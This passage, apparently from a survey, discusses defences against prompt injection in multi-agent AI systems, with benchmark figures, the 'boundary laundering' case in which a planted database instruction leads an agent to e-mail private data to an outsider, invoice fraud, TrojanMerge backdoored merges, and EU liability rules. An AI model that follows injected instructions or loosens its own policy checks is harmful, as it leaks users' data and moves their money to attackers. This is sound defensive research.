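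The table compares the systems running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 under attack. One of them, Progent, checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates during the task. The last two columns show how many ReplanInject attacks succeeded if the user approved every request, and if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | ReplanInject tasks completed | Attacks, careless user | Attacks, attentive user |
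|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 59% | 13% | no requests |
| CaMeL | 51% | 9% | 0% | no requests |
| FIDES | 39% | 3% | 0% | no requests |
| FIDES with approvals | 84% | 75% | 6% | 0% |
| Progent | 85% | 56% | 7% | 6% |
| Trident | 82% | 64% | 3% | 0% |

All AgentDojo attacks failed against this model even without a defence, so only the ReplanInject figures show what the defences add. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) warns that a low attack success rate can mean either that the model refused or that an outside check stopped the attack.

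The results support the objection that strict rules remove the flexibility people use agents for. CaMeL and FIDES stopped every attack but completed fewer than a tenth of the tasks. The Trident team designed both the benchmark and one of the systems tested, and chose tasks on which fixed plans were bound to fail. The weakness is still real, because such tasks are common in office work.

Asking the user to approve actions restores much of the flexibility but weakens the guarantee. FIDES with approvals completed the most tasks, but its formal guarantee doesn't cover actions the user has approved. Trident still applies the company's general policy to approved actions. It made about one request per attacked run, and only 6% to 9% of the requests showed the attacker's action. A user who sees mostly harmless requests may stop reading them.

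Labels further reduce flexibility in teams of agents. If an agent's context stays untrusted after it reads one e-mail, and each agent passes the label on, the label can spread until it blocks ordinary work, a problem called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. With five working agents and 4 sensitive tool calls out of 20, sending all messages through an orchestrator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Linking every agent directly avoids this increase, but 20 agents then have 190 links to monitor instead of 20. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

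### Watching the pattern of messages

A defender can look for agents that behave abnormally instead of writing rules in advance. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as lines. After each round of discussion, a neural network uses each agent's messages and those of its neighbours to estimate how likely the agent is to be under attack. The system then cuts the outgoing lines of suspicious agents, so they can still receive messages but can't send any.

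In one test, a chain of agents running on GPT-4o mini answered exam questions while some of them spread false answers. Over three rounds, the attack success rate rose from 19.6% to 34.5% without the defence, but only to 22.0% with it. The defence did less against an attack through tools on Llama 3.1 70B, where the final rate was 60.8% with it and 69.6% without it.

Other researchers have confirmed part of this. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) reports that G-Safeguard also reduced the spread of false information among the user agents of a recommendation system. G-Safeguard has to learn from labelled examples of attacks, but a successor described in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) doesn't, and it was nearly as accurate. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) counts G-Safeguard among the detectors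 that stay fixed while attackers change their methods. *GroupGuard* (2026) objects that most work of this kind considers single malicious agents and overlooks coordinated groups. Robust aggregation in federated learning has a similar weakness, because colluding participants can make one another look normal.

G-Safeguard would probably miss the invoice fraud because every message in it looks routine. It also acts only at the end of a round, when the payer may already have sent the money.

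### Four defences on one system

In September 2026, Paul and Nandy combined several of these measures in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. Their test system had six agents that analysed financial documents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 kinds of injection, with 50 texts each, on three models from 2024, and report the highest success rate among the models. The table gives the rates by attack route, and its last column covers attacks that disrupt how the orchestrator assigns and collects work.

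| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

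No single measure protected every route, which is a good argument for combining several. Paul and Nandy report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, the bottom row averages 3.2% with the same number of texts for each kind of injection, and they don't explain why this differs from 4.2%.

Two other figures are puzzling. Signing cut injection through messages by 91%, although one attack in that group has a compromised agent put instructions into its own output. The agent would normally sign that output correctly, as the mail agent does in the invoice fraud. The filters inspected every message that entered or left an agent, yet injection through messages stayed at 31%.

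Results from one system show that the four measures can work together with little added delay (4.7% here), but not what the rates would be with other agents, models or tasks. Paul and Nandy refined their texts against the agents' instructions but not against the new defences, and they accept that adaptive attackers may succeed more often. They also don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed. The finding that a fully compromised agent couldn't call tools outside its role is the most likely to hold elsewhere, because it follows from the design.

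### Detection and enforcement against attackers who adapt

A detector has to recognise an attack, so an attacker can keep rewording the attack until the detector misses it. Adaptive attackers broke all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Training the model to resist attacks has the same weakness. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that a substantial share of attacks succeeded against even the most robust current model it tested, and that more succeeded when the attacker could make more attempts.

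Detection can also limit what a system can do. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector called PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Newly generated attacks still succeeded against it 8.2% of the time.

Under enforcement, rewording an e-mail doesn't make its account number trusted, so the attacker needs a different approach. The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, it reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to beat Progent did no better, at 2.6%. They tried only one such attack and caution that a stronger, automatically optimised one might succeed. The ReplanInject tests showed that injected text can lead the model that updates Progent's rules to loosen them. Trident's own team used adaptive attacks to raise the success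 rate against it from about 4% to 10%, but only if the user approved every request.

Some detectors check whether a tool call was authorised, as enforcement does. Language models don't record which text led to a call, so *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this from the model's attention (the internal weights that link each output to parts of the input). It then checks whether the source of that text had the authority to request the call. The method requires access to the model's internals. It caught 93% of unauthorised calls but wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones, so an agent that makes 100 legitimate calls a day would trigger about seven false alarms.

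Fair comparisons of defences are rare. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains that a fixed plan makes the injected text irrelevant on many benchmark tasks and makes others impossible to complete. *AgentAntibody* (2026) reports that nearly all the defences tested on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, were either insecure or far too restrictive. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), new attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against CaMeL and 7.5% against the detector PromptArmor, but agents completed 27.5% of tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor.

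Many users would reasonably choose the detector for drafting replies or sorting mail. But a failure rate of several per cent is too high for payments and other irreversible actions, especially if an attacker can try repeatedly. A company can apply strict rules to those few actions and leave the rest flexible.

### Whether separate guarantees add up

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the system as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator handled the text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the orchestrator as its user. The notification agent therefore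 received the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and also e-mailed the data to an outsider.

They call this boundary laundering and show that it is a general problem. Suppose a system has at least two agents, one of which can read untrusted data. If agents can use tool results when writing requests to each other, there is some user request that lets untrusted data determine another agent's plan. The system as a whole then lacks the guarantee that each agent has on its own.

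The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of sealed values, which keep their labels when they are passed on. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. For example, a payment agent would receive an instruction to pay the supplier the enclosed amount, but its planning model would never read that amount.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% probably understates the danger of laundering, because these attacks came from a benchmark for single agents. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the loss may shrink as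 models improve.

The guarantee covers only teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from one other agent. There is no equivalent proof for agents that share a memory or message each other freely. Outside data can still determine which of the steps already in the plan run, and the current software can miss some of these indirect influences.

A rule that limits each action can also fail to limit the combined effect of several actions over time. If a rule caps each payment at $5,000, an attacker who can trigger ten payments can move $50,000 without breaking it. Trident's policies therefore count earlier calls. They protect only against unauthorised actions, not against information leaks. For example, accepting a meeting reveals to the sender that the user is free at that time.

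These systems depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that whatever the user types is labelled as trusted, even if it is a stranger's text that the user has pasted in. Cai and Wen (2026) add in *Ghost in the Agent* that outside text can influence an agent through rephrasing, the agent's decisions and memories from earlier sessions. Their tool traces such influence better than FIDES does, but only after the fact. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system that follows data across several agents and applies fixed rules to the result, but a language model supplies part of the information about where the data went, so the same attack may get a different verdict on another run.

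Multi-CaMeL also assumes that the same trusted software runs every agent. If the payer belonged to a bank and the reader to its customer, the bank would have to rely on labels that the customer's software attached. A signature could prove who sent the labels, but not that they were correct.

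## Responsibility and rules when several parties supply the parts

When a bank's agent pays a fraudster because its customer's agent passed on a false account number, both programs may have worked as designed, but somebody still has to bear the loss. Accountability for a combined system means being able to say who had to prevent a harm, who can show what happened, and who must repair the damage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count accountability among the security objectives of language-model systems, and treat audit records, provenance and the ability to undo what a system has done as part of it.

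A company that trains and runs its own model can usually answer for all of this itself. Responsibility is harder to assign in these cases:

- A small company downloads three fine-tuned models from strangers, merges them and offers the result to customers as a chatbot. Each download refuses dangerous requests, but the chatbot answers them.
- A company's agent tells its bank's agent to pay an invoice, using an account number from a fraudster's e-mail.
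- Ten hospitals train a model jointly through a server that a software firm runs. Either one hospital sends harmful updates, or the firm reconstructs patient records from an honest hospital's updates.

| Case | Who could have prevented the harm | Who can show what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merged chatbot | The company, by testing the finished merge, and any uploader who tampered with a model | The company, if it kept the original files and the merging settings |
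| Two companies' agents | The customer, by not accepting account numbers from e-mails, and the bank, by checking the payee separately | Each company, but only for its own agent |
| Hospitals | The hospitals and the firm, by limiting updates and using secure aggregation | Possibly nobody, because secure aggregation hides what each hospital sent |

In the hospital case, the measure that protects patients from the firm also removes the evidence against a saboteur. The hospitals could reduce this problem by keeping copies of their updates and sending the server a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After an incident, an investigator could demand the copies and check them against the hashes. But the investigator could then try to reconstruct patient records from the individual updates.

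### Records of a model's parts

A bill of materials for a model lists its components. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend such lists as a defence against tampering in the supply chain, along with signed model files and builds that others can reproduce. For the chatbot, the list would contain the base model, a hash of each download, the merging algorithm and the coefficients.

With this list, an investigator can rebuild the chatbot, leaving out one download at a time, and see when the harm disappears. Suppose two of the three strangers were the same attacker using TrojanMerge, whose parts cause most of their harm only when combined. Leaving out either of the attacker's downloads should restore most of the refusals, but leaving out the third stranger's download should not.

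These records identify files more reliably than they identify people. A signature can show which account uploaded a model, but anyone can open an account under an invented name. The list must also go back several generations, because people publish merges of other merges. Its main use may be to limit the damage when researchers find that an upload is poisoned, because everyone with its hash on their list then knows they have to rebuild.

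### Proof that an agent may act for someone

The corresponding proposal for agents is to record who authorized them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines authenticated delegation as instructing an AI system so that third parties can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions. The bank could check all this before paying. According to the paper, the mechanism could be much like the one people already use to let an application read their calendar.

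Many agents have no identity of their own. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards institute, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents. If a finance director does this, any payment made with that password appears in the bank's records as the director's, whether the director or the agent made it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, tied to the person or system that operates it, with narrow permissions and credentials that soon expire.

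The same post warns against asking people to approve too many actions, because they learn to click "allow" without reading. Besides the security risk, a company could present such a click as proof that the user accepted responsibility, although the user had no realistic chance of checking the request.

Payment systems can tie the authority to a particular transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed mandate records the user's authorisation and contains a hash of the transaction. If the mandate covers the account number and someone later changes that number, the transaction no longer matches the hash. The protection is weaker if the user signs a mandate that an agent filled in from the fraudster's invoice, because the signature then covers the false number.

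*Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that checks each transaction against the organisation's current record of who may do what. The protocol reserves the amount against a per-transaction limit and a total limit before it issues a single-use credential. The total limit stops an attacker from splitting a large theft into several permitted payments.

### How SAGA controls contact between agents

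Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, turned several of these ideas into working software. SAGA has a central service, called the Provider, which keeps a register of users and their agents. Contact between two agents works as follows:

1. Each user registers with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that the user is human.
2. The user registers an agent, ties it to a device, and sets a contact policy that lists who may contact it.
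3. An agent that wants to make contact asks the Provider. If the policy allows it, the Provider supplies the other agent's address and a one-time key.
4. The two agents use this key to derive a shared secret. The receiving agent then issues an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. The agents communicate directly until the token runs out, and then need a new one-time key.

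Suppose the bank allows the company's agent five keys, and each token covers 20 requests. If a fraudster takes over the agent, the fraudster can make at most 100 requests before the bank has to renew the agent's allowance. Tokens with lower limits reduce the damage further but send agents back to the Provider more often. Syros and colleagues tested SAGA on scheduling, expense reports and joint writing, and reported little added delay and no loss in completed tasks.

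SAGA would not stop the invoice fraud if the bank had approved the company's agent as a contact, because a valid token doesn't show where the account number came from. SAGA would help with the investigation, since the register links the agent to a person. An agent's identifier also doesn't describe its weights, so the agent could keep the same registration if the company replaced its model with a merge of three strangers' uploads.

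### Who watches the Provider

A service that decides which agents may communicate is an attractive target. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that an attacker who controls part of SAGA's Provider could admit users without checking that they were human, steal e-mail addresses and login details, hand out extra keys, and ignore an owner's request to shut down an agent. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru had also worked on SAGA.

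Keeping several copies of the register doesn't solve this. The replication method suggested for SAGA can survive two crashed machines out of five, but it assumes that the remaining machines don't send false information. Laws and colleagues therefore built a version that requires a quorum of machines to agree on each operation, so that it still works if some of them do. It handled the most common requests at only about 1% of SAGA's rate.

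Versions with less overhead try to detect a dishonest Provider instead. SAGA kept about 95% of its capacity when the Provider's logs were monitored, and about 85% when agents sent test requests. If the Provider answered a random 5% of all requests falsely, fifty test requests would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A Provider that lies only about one victim would be much harder to catch this way. Laws and colleagues note that detection also comes too late for stolen data, because an attacker can keep using it after the owner has replaced the compromised machine.

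They also propose a mixed design that gives the slower protection only to the agents with the most privileges. At best, this doubled SAGA's response time. It seems a sensible compromise for a bank, but somebody has to decide which agents are important enough, and attackers will look for a less protected agent that an important one trusts.

### What an identifier gives away

Identifying agents can also expose the people who use them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, accepts that identification helps establish liability, but worries that it will let services connect one person's activities across many sites. In her example, a traveller asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions reveal much more than a list of the airline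 websites the agent visited.

This is another form of compositional leakage. The airline, the clinic and the recruiter may each learn something harmless, but a shared identifier lets them combine it. Flanagan points out that proving an agent's authority doesn't necessarily require revealing who granted it. An airline may need to know only that somebody has authorised the agent to spend $400.

One way to preserve accountability is to give a person a different identifier for each service and have an intermediary keep the list that links these identifiers to the person. The intermediary would open the list only after an incident. But this again creates a central party that users must trust, and attackers would have reason to steal its list.

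The technical standards are also unsettled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals that are both named AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth, which MCP already uses. Companies that adopt either one early may have to change their software later, and agents built on different standards may be unable to check each other's authority.

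### Frameworks for agents

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines to support standards written by industry. As part of NIST's work on agents, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project meant to produce a practical guide showing companies how to identify agents, limit their authority, log their actions and track the sources of their inputs. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the proposal. NIST has since begun a series of posts that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

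The proposal concentrates on agents inside a company and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it may help the company control its own mail agent sooner than it helps the bank decide whether to believe that agent. Beyond identity, Booth and colleagues also ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user may see the combined answer. An access rule that checks each source separately would miss sensitivity that comes from the combination, as it would have missed that three permitted answers together identified Anna.

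NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay selects and adjusts the controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists teams of agents as a proposed use case. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As of 20 October, the project page linked to only one draft overlay text, an annotated outline for predictive AI.

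Other organisations have covered threats between agents in more detail. OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of the top ten security risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Its separate guide to threats in multi-agent systems uses MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance method that divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider group of agents. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for companies that deploy agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in 2025.

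| Framework | What it asks, and of whom | Status | Attacks and failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST agent identity project | Would show companies how to identify agents, restrict them and record their actions | Draft proposal for a voluntary guide | Misused credentials, excessive permissions, prompt injection |
| NIST overlays | Would adapt existing security controls for organisations that run AI, including teams of agents | Multi-agent overlay proposed | Threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information |
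| OWASP top ten | Asks developers and security teams to check for ten groups of risks | Voluntary | Hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned components and memories, insecure messages, failures that spread |
| MAESTRO and OWASP's multi-agent guide | Ask security teams to look for threats in each layer and between layers | Voluntary | A broad range, from poisoned data to harmful interaction between agents |
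| Singapore's framework | Asks companies that deploy agents to limit risks in advance, assign human responsibility, add technical controls and inform users | Voluntary | Mainly unauthorised or mistaken actions and data leaks |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's report | Recommends research and policy to developers, researchers and governments | Research report | Collusion, conflict, failed coordination and security problems specific to groups |

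OWASP's top ten is the most directly useful of these to the payments agent's developers. It treats an agent's identity, its messages and its supply chain as separate sources of risk, so a developer who works through it should notice that a signed message can still carry a false account number. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report covers harms that a list of flaws in individual agents would miss, such as collusion, but it gives a company less that it can implement immediately.

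Most of these documents contain only general supply-chain advice for the company that merged the chatbot, and even less for the hospitals, because the frameworks are mainly about agents. None of the voluntary frameworks specifies who must repair the damage. A company can write the missing duties into a contract with its bank, but it has no contract with an anonymous uploader.

### The EU AI Act and the merged chatbot

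The EU AI Act binds companies and puts most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A deployer, who uses a system at work, has fewer duties. The bank might be the provider of its payments agent, for example, and the deployer of a screening tool it bought.

A company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system, such as software that selects job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply information. Suppliers of components must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. People who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence don't have to make such an agreement,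 but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

Separate duties apply to the providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on their models, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also test them adversarially. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission gave an indicative rule for when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider. It applies if

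computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

If the modifier can't find out the second figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. A modifier who becomes a provider is responsible only for the modification.

Suppose the three strangers all started from Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the weights by the tokens and by 6:

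6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of this is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Merging three models takes roughly ten operations per weight, or 8 × 10¹⁰ in total, so the merge falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 3 trillion. If the strangers each used 100 million tokens for fine-tuning, that would add about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations across the three models, and the total would still fall short by a factor of more than 16,000.

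The threshold is based on the assumption that a modification that uses little computation changes a model only slightly. Merging is a clear exception, as the TrojanMerge experiments showed. Under this rule, the company could publish such a merged model without becoming its provider as defined for general-purpose models.

The Act's rules for AI systems narrow this gap. The threshold applies to models, but the company is also the provider of an AI system, the chatbot. If it offered the chatbot for a high-risk purpose, it would have to meet the requirements for accuracy, robustness and security, however little computation the merge had used. For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the Act mainly requires the company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

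A high threshold also spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork. A better rule for merges might depend on how they behave. For instance, publishers could run a standard safety test on the merged model and publish its score next to those of its components. This would require few resources, but it would still miss backdoors with unknown triggers.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective component makes a product defective and injures someone, the victim can claim full compensation from either the product's manufacturer or the component's manufacturer. The two manufacturers then divide the cost between themselves.

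However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the three strangers are hobbyists, only the company that merged their models and sells the chatbot is liable. This is hard on a company that an attacker deceived, but it places responsibility on the only party that can test the merged model and that the victim can find.

The directive covers injuries, damage to property and the loss of private data, and only individuals can claim, so the company that lost money to the fraudster cannot use it. The company's dispute with the bank would probably depend on their contract and on whether the company had authorised the payment. Authenticated delegation would strengthen the bank's case, because the bank could show that a properly authorised agent had made the request. The company would then need its own records to show that the bank should have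 noticed something wrong.

### Hospitals that share a model and a duty

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives the main duties to controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data. If several parties decide this together, they are joint controllers. They must agree who does what, such as who answers patients' questions, but patients can exercise their rights against any of them.

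Hospitals that design a study together and choose how to train the model are probably joint controllers for the training. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data, so a hospital can't avoid responsibility just because it never saw the other hospitals' records. The court has also held that joint controllers need not share responsibility equally. The software firm is a processor if it only follows the hospitals' instructions, but it may become a controller if it uses the updates to improve its own products.

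Suppose two hospitals share responsibility for an unlawful leak that causes a patient €10,000 of damage. The patient can claim the full amount from either hospital, which can then recover the other's share. A hospital avoids liability if it proves it was in no way responsible for the leak. Proving this requires records that secure aggregation may have prevented anyone from collecting.

All this applies to the exchanged updates only if they are personal data. Under the GDPR, that depends on whether someone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, considering cost, time and technology. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, applied a similar test to trained models in December 2024. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training set, directly or through queries, is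 insignificant.

The experiments on gradients suggest that whether updates count as personal data will differ between projects. Updates from a small network trained on patient tables should usually count if the server's operator could manipulate the model. The case is weaker when a modern network is trained on large batches of photographs and the server follows the protocol. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that pseudonymised data can be personal data for one party and not for another, depending on their means of identifying people. An individual update might therefore be personal data in the firm's hands, while the sum of many updates might not be.

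Merging can also change whether a model is anonymous. A hospital might reasonably conclude that nobody can extract patient details from its finished model, and publish it. If someone then merges it with a phishing model trained to extract such details, the merged model may reveal more than the original. A test for anonymity should therefore consider what others could combine with a published model, although no hospital can try every combination.

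### Extend the old rules or write new ones

NIST argues in *Back to the Future* that developers should build agent security on existing standards for identity and access, because shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive permissions are familiar problems. The flaws in MCP servers support this view, since they include request forgery, which is much older than agents. A white paper by the OpenID Foundation (2025) describes resources that can already secure today's agents, but treats delegated authority and access control for highly autonomous agents as unsolved.

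Several readers who commented on NIST's post think the old standards leave out the most important part. One argues that even when every identity is known and every permission is valid, nobody may be able to tell whether the agents still follow the original intention. Another, who works on a competing approach at Hushmesh, adds that a company that trusts another company's agent also trusts the other company's infrastructure, operators and key management, and that these dependencies accumulate as agents combine. The Hushmesh commenter has a clear commercial interest, but the bank does depend on another party in this way when it relies on labels from its customer's software.

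The work on CaMeL more firmly supports rules about how agents interact. Each of the three agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' example followed its own security rules, but the system still sent private data to an outsider. A regulator who assessed the agents separately would have approved all of them. Better passwords would not have prevented the leak either, because it did not involve a stolen password.

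NIST's approach is still the right place to begin, because a bank that can't tell an agent from its owner can't apply a rule about agents. Some newer standards also begin to cover interaction. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that each passes on less authority than it received. Existing standards mostly don't require the parties to pass on the source of the information as well. Under such a duty, the company's agent in the invoice example would have to state that the account number came from an e-mail, and the bank's agent would have to check it against another record before paying.

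It is not yet known whether any of these frameworks has reduced attacks. NIST's multi-agent overlay is still a proposal. Syros and colleagues analyzed SAGA's security and measured its performance, and their results show that the design is practical but not how many attacks it would prevent in ordinary use. The evidence for particular controls is better. A combination of measures stopped most attacks in Paul and Nandy's test system, and the frameworks recommend several of those measures.

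That is only indirect evidence for a framework, because a company can adopt one on paper and configure the controls badly. A direct test would compare the number of successful attacks, counted the same way, at similar companies that did and did not adopt it. Counts of reported incidents could mislead, since a company that starts logging its agents' actions will probably discover attacks it used to miss.
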